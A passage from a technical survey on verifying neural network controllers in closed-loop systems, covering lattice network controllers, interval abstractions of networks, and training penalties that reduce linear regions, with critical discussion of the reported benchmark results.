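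Near the docking point, the command is a fixed matrix times the state. Silva and Silvestre construct a region there that the spacecraft cannot leave under any permitted disturbance. Once the whole reachable set lies inside this region, they can stop computing it, because the constraints will hold at every later step. For a controller that plans 51 steps ahead, the table takes up 10.5 megabytes and returns a command in less than 300 nanoseconds. These figures are for running the controller on board and don't include the time needed to verify it.

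For a loop with a ReLU controller, an engineer could look for a similar region around the equilibrium, provided no neuron's splitting plane passes through it.

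## Controllers restructured to produce fewer pieces

The remedies so far change only how the analysis describes sets. An engineer who can also change the controller can choose a structure that limits the number of pieces per call, or train the network to cut sets less often. If the controller must stay fixed, the analysis can replace it with a smaller network whose outputs include all of the controller's commands.

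### Lattice controllers

Ferlez and Shoukry analysed linear plants with a controller called a two-level lattice network. It computes several affine functions of the state and arranges them in groups, which may overlap. It then takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these minima. For example, a controller that pushes a state x towards zero, with a command limited to between −1 and 1, needs three affine functions and two groups:

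u = max( min(1, −2x), −1 ).

The command is 1 for x below −0.5, −2x between −0.5 and 0.5, and −1 above 0.5. The controller is still a ReLU network, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The min or max of a larger group can be computed by repeating these operations on pairs.

The output can switch from one affine function to another only where the two are equal. With r functions, this happens on at most r(r − 1)/2 planes. Within each region between the planes, the order of the functions by value never changes, so every minimum and maximum equals the same function throughout and the controller is affine. By the region-counting bound for planes, the number of regions grows at most like r^(2n) for n state variables. With two state variables and 32 functions, there are at most 496 lines and 123,257 regions. If the network also has 32 groups of 32 entries each, it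 makes 1,023 pairwise comparisons, so the general bound for its neurons would be at least 2^1023.

To compute the exact next set, the analysis intersects the current set with each region and applies that region's affine map. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that for a fixed number of state variables, this takes time polynomial in the number of neurons, but the exponent can be very high. Their bound has a factor of r^8 for two state variables and r^128 for six. This factor comes from computing the half-space description of each mapped piece, a description that stars do not need.

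The lattice structure also keeps the number of non-empty stars in the exact star algorithm polynomial after one call. Within one region, the ReLU in each comparison is either always on or always off. Some implementations use extra neurons to pass values between layers, but these add only the planes where one of the r functions is zero.

### Why the bound does not carry over to many steps

The theorem limits how many pieces a single control step can produce from one convex set. With eight functions and two state variables, the limit is 407. Applying the same limit to each piece allows about 67 million pieces after three steps.

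Loop 1 in the hand-worked examples shows that the exponential growth can happen. Its controller, ReLU(x − 0.5), is the lattice network max(0, x − 0.5), which has two affine functions in two groups of one. This is almost the smallest possible lattice controller, yet the number of stars doubles at every step.

Rewriting the whole run as a single lattice network does not help either. After ten steps, the function from the starting state to the current state has 1,024 different affine pieces, and a lattice network needs a separate affine function for each. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a similar limit for another exact rewriting. Checking T steps at once requires T copies of the controller in the formula, which can make the problem intractable, so the paper also considers analysing a few steps at a time, although this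 introduces over-approximation.

### One bounding box per step

Ferlez and Shoukry's tool, L-TLLBox, passes a single box from step to step, as the merged star method did for the braking car, but it computes the box differently.

The method relies on an earlier tool, *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021), which checks whether a lattice network's output stays within given limits. The max-min formula makes the upper limit easy to check, because the command exceeds a value b exactly when all the functions in at least one group exceed b. This check takes one linear program per group. Checking a lower limit a only requires knowing which functions are below a. That involves r planes, one for each function, instead of about r²/2, which halves the main exponent from 2n to n. A binary search over the limits then gives the range of commands.

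L-TLLBox first encloses the current states in a box, cuts it into 2^n smaller boxes and bounds the commands over each. If the range of commands is narrow enough, the tool adds its effect to the range of Ax over the small box. This combines every state in the small box with every command, but the commands there are so similar that the error stays below a chosen tolerance. If the range is too wide, the tool cuts the small box again and repeats the check. Finally, it encloses all the results in one box for the next step. (The printed pseudocode leaves out the plant's contribution when it updates this box, although the accompanying text has it right.)

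The number of cuts L-TLLBox makes depends on how much the command varies. A controller whose graph has many tiny sawteeth has many affine pieces, but its commands all lie in a narrow range, so L-TLLBox needs few boxes, while an exact analysis would need a piece for every tooth.

Ferlez and Shoukry state that the over-approximation depends only on the tolerance and the dynamics, not on the controller. This can be true only if "dynamics" means the whole closed loop, because the box also contains unreachable states, and a controller that responds sharply to them will enlarge the next box.

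### The comparison with NNV

Ferlez and Shoukry took 40 lattice networks from a benchmark of the 2022 neural network verification competition, ten each with 8, 16, 24 and 32 affine functions. Each network had as many groups as affine functions, two inputs and one output. They paired each network with a randomly generated linear plant and a polytope of initial states, and ran three control steps on one processor core with a limit of four days.

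L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems, whereas NNV in its approximate setting finished only 11, the ten smallest and one with 16 functions. On these 11, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. The largest speed-up was on the problem with 16 functions, which took L-TLLBox 25 seconds and NNV 139,000 seconds, or almost 39 hours.

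These ratios do not measure the time saved by avoiding exact pieces, because neither tool carried an exact union from step to step. If NNV used the approximate star setting, it did not split any sets and would have spent its time on linear programs that grew with every crossing neuron. Lattice networks have many neurons for the functions they compute.

NNV also received the networks in a fully connected format, without information about their minima and maxima. The test therefore shows that a specialised tool is much faster on the networks it was built for, but not whether a lattice controller is easier to verify than an ordinary controller that does the same job with fewer neurons. For comparison, NNV's merged analysis of an ordinary cruise controller with 100 neurons took about ten seconds for a safe case. The plants were random, so none of the 40 controllers had been designed for its plant.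 Three steps are also too few to show how the error of the boxes accumulates.

Fast BATLLNN's specialisation limits where it can be used. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) notes that it could enter only the lattice benchmark.

### What conversion can cost

Most existing controllers are ordinary deep networks. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network has an equivalent form made of minima and maxima of affine functions. In principle, then, all of these controllers can be converted, but the resulting form can be very large. A construction in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) uses 2^S linear functions for a network with S hidden neurons, which is about 10^30 for the cruise controller.

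A particular network may need far fewer affine functions, but some need exponentially many. Ten steps of Loop 1, written as one deep network, take only 20 neurons, two per step, while the equivalent lattice network needs at least 1,024 affine functions. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, acknowledge this problem and cite a family of deep networks whose lattice versions grow exponentially. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the lattice network can therefore still take exponential time in the size of the original. They also point out, however, that a lattice network stores an affine function only once, even if the controller uses it in many separate regions.

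In the Fast BATLLNN paper, Ferlez and colleagues do not examine conversion, but they suggest that faster verification very likely justifies the computation needed for it. This seems too optimistic for deep networks with exponentially many affine pieces.

Designing the controller as a lattice network from the start avoids having to convert it later. *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) shows how to choose the architecture before training. If some other controller can meet the specification, the method finds a lattice architecture large enough to meet it too. Training still has to find suitable weights.

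### Replacing neurons with intervals

In *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Lal and Prabhakar analysed a smaller network in place of the controller, without changing the controller itself. They merged several neurons of a layer into one and gave the new neuron intervals as weights, each wide enough to contain the corresponding weights of all the neurons it replaced. They also labelled the new neuron with the number of neurons it replaced.

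Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(3x) for x between 0 and 1, and the output is twice the first plus the second, or 5x. The merged neuron has an incoming weight between 1 and 3, an outgoing weight between 1 and 2, and a label of two, which doubles its contribution. The output can therefore be anything from 2x to 12x. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1.25 give the true output, 5x.

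The same argument applies to any ReLU network. The merged neurons' outputs are never negative, so their weighted sum equals the number of neurons times their average output times some average of their weights, and this average weight lies in the interval. Some choice of incoming weights also produces the average output. The interval network can therefore produce every command that the original can, along with many others.

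To analyse the interval network with stars, Lal and Prabhakar build two ordinary networks, one from the lower ends of the intervals and one from the upper ends. They first divide the input set so that no input changes sign within a part, then take the convex hull of the two networks' outputs. Their theorem is that every output of the interval network lies between those of the two ordinary networks.

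The interval network over-approximates the controller, but the published way of analysing it can miss some of the interval network's outputs when weights after the first layer are negative. For example, if two merged neurons can each output anything from 1 to 3, subtracting the second from the first can give anything from −2 to 2, but the lower network computes 1 − 1 = 0 and the upper one 3 − 3 = 0.

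In the loop, Lal and Prabhakar add the set of commands to the set of states, which also loses the pairing between them.

Their first benchmark runs each of four ACAS Xu networks once and checks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold. The paper prints the threshold as 1012, which must mean 10^12. Merging neurons in groups of eight took about 1.2 seconds per network and gave upper bounds between 1.5 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15. Groups of four took 2 seconds and were still too imprecise to prove the property. Groups of two took between 3.7 and 5.6 seconds and proved it for all four networks, with bounds between 3.9 × 10^10 and 3.3 × 10^11. But Katz and colleagues, who introduced this property, set the threshold at 1,500, and even the lowest of these bounds is more than 20 million times higher.

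The second benchmark is a loop based on a cart with a rotating weight. It has four state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the average time per control step and the computed range of the fourth state variable, which equals the last command.

| Steps | Original: time (s) | Original: range | 7 neurons per layer: time (s) | Range | 13 neurons per layer: time (s) | Range |
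|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.73 | 2.64 to 2.84 | 0.11 | 6 to 3.1 × 10^7 | 0.23 | 5 to 6.8 × 10^6 |
| 4 | 19.67 | 3.25 to 3.38 | 0.47 | 0 to 2.3 × 10^14 | 2.21 | 0 to 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 6 | 16.86 | 2.80 to 2.94 | 0.96 | 0 to 1.7 × 10^21 | 3.42 | 0 to 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 8 | 14.29 | misprinted | 1.46 | 0 to 7.8 × 10^20 | 4.20 | 0 to 1.2 × 10^18 |

The smaller network is about 125 times faster for two steps and ten times faster for eight, but its ranges are far too wide to prove anything useful about the loop. An over-approximation must contain the original network's range, but after two steps neither reduced network's range does. Negative weights could be the cause, or the table may contain an error.

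Lal and Prabhakar attribute the rising time per step to the growing number of stars. This fits the reduced networks, whose time per step increases 13-fold and 18-fold between two and eight steps, while the original network's time hardly changes. The difference is probably because the reduced networks produce enormous sets, which cross zero at more of their few neurons. Fewer neurons do not guarantee slower growth in the number of stars if the sets become much larger.

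### Training for fewer linear regions

Training can also reduce the number of splits directly. *OVERT* (2021) describes an early test of this on a controller in a loop, using an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The result was encouraging, but the paper leaves open how the penalty affected the controller's performance.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more targeted penalty. It compares the activation patterns of neighbouring states and applies only where a neuron's input has different signs at the two states, so that a splitting plane passes between them. Removing such planes should also reduce the number of crossing neurons. This would help hybrid zonotopes as well as stars, because the hybrid zonotope method in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop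 Recurrent Neural Networks* needs a binary factor only for each crossing neuron.

They applied the penalty to two networks other than the controller, which was a linear rule with limits in eight of their nine tasks and an existing neural network in the ninth. The first network approximated the plant when its equations were nonlinear, or the whole closed loop in the ninth task. The second, the value network, marked the states from which the system should remain safe. A solver then checked that all marked states satisfy the safety constraint and that no step leads out of the marked region. If both hold, the loop is safe for unlimited time. This check does not propagate sets from step to step.

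The penalty cut the estimated number of linear regions about fivefold for the plant networks and fourfold for the value networks. Yang and colleagues counted the distinct activation patterns among a million random states, so the true numbers are higher. The effect on verification time was larger:

| Task | No penalty (s) | Weight decay (s) | Activation pattern penalty (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30.0 | 0.91 | 3.9 |
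| Lane keeping | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 2,597.5 | 12.42 | 11.6 |
| Quadrotor | over two hours of training | 141.01 | 2.9 |
| Cart and pole | over two hours of training | 133.18 | 171.5 |

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also worked and was sometimes better. The number of regions cannot explain the whole speed-up. Lane keeping has a linear plant, so only the value network changed, yet verification became 145 times faster.

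As the penalty increased, the plant networks became less accurate and the value networks classified fewer of the safe states as safe. Both losses were small at first and then grew faster. Since the controllers stayed the same, the penalty reduced the accuracy of the model and the size of the verified region without reducing control performance.

Outside control, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) also found that regularisation made solvers faster. In some cases, a moderate L1 penalty improved accuracy on new data as well. Dropout, however, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the optimisation problems harder to solve.

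### Training for tighter or simpler closed loops

Other methods change the controller but do not aim to reduce the number of regions, so the exact sets do not necessarily become simpler. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, use exact sets during training and push them away from the unsafe region. They trained networks with up to 240 neurons, and in one example the controller keeps a system with affine dynamics inside a given set forever.

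In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) penalise the volume of the boxes that a fast over-approximate method computes at every step. On a unicycle model that has to reach a goal, a strong penalty gave much tighter boxes than a weak one. The sampled trajectories were almost identical, so verification became easier here with almost no loss of performance. They do not report how many neurons crossed zero. For an obstacle course, they also trained an affine controller, which has no neurons to split. Its trajectories avoided the obstacles, but the boxes still overlapped them, so the looseness must have come from the nonlinear plant and the boxes themselves.

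*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) likewise trains controllers for tight bounds over several steps. It allows different network parameters for different initial states because a single controller for all of them is hard to verify. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) divides the state space into boxes and adds a layer that feeds the network the bounds of the current box, so all states in a box receive the same command. Bak and Tran's rounded ACAS Xu has the same property, but here the rounding is already present during training.

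Imitation can also produce a simpler controller. *Cocktail* (2021) describes how to combine several expert controllers and train one simpler network to copy them. The training also keeps the network's Lipschitz constant low, which limits how fast the command can change with the state. The resulting controller used about as much energy as the combination of experts, or less. A low Lipschitz constant limits how much the controller can stretch the pieces between steps, but it does not remove splitting planes.

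*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that a large enough network can imitate the original controller closely, but the product of the width and depth it prescribes is in the hundreds of thousands. In an example with two state variables, a trained network with three hidden layers of eight neurons was enough. By the region-counting bound, that network can cut a set into at most 50,653 pieces per call, compared with 2^24 (about 17 million) activation patterns.

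The closed-loop proof for this network verifies that the network's command never differs from the original controller's by more than 0.000905 in the relevant region, then uses a stability argument to cover all later steps instead of tracking sets over time. Because the network only imitates the original controller, the guarantee is weaker. The state is certain to converge to a region around the target, but not necessarily to the target itself.
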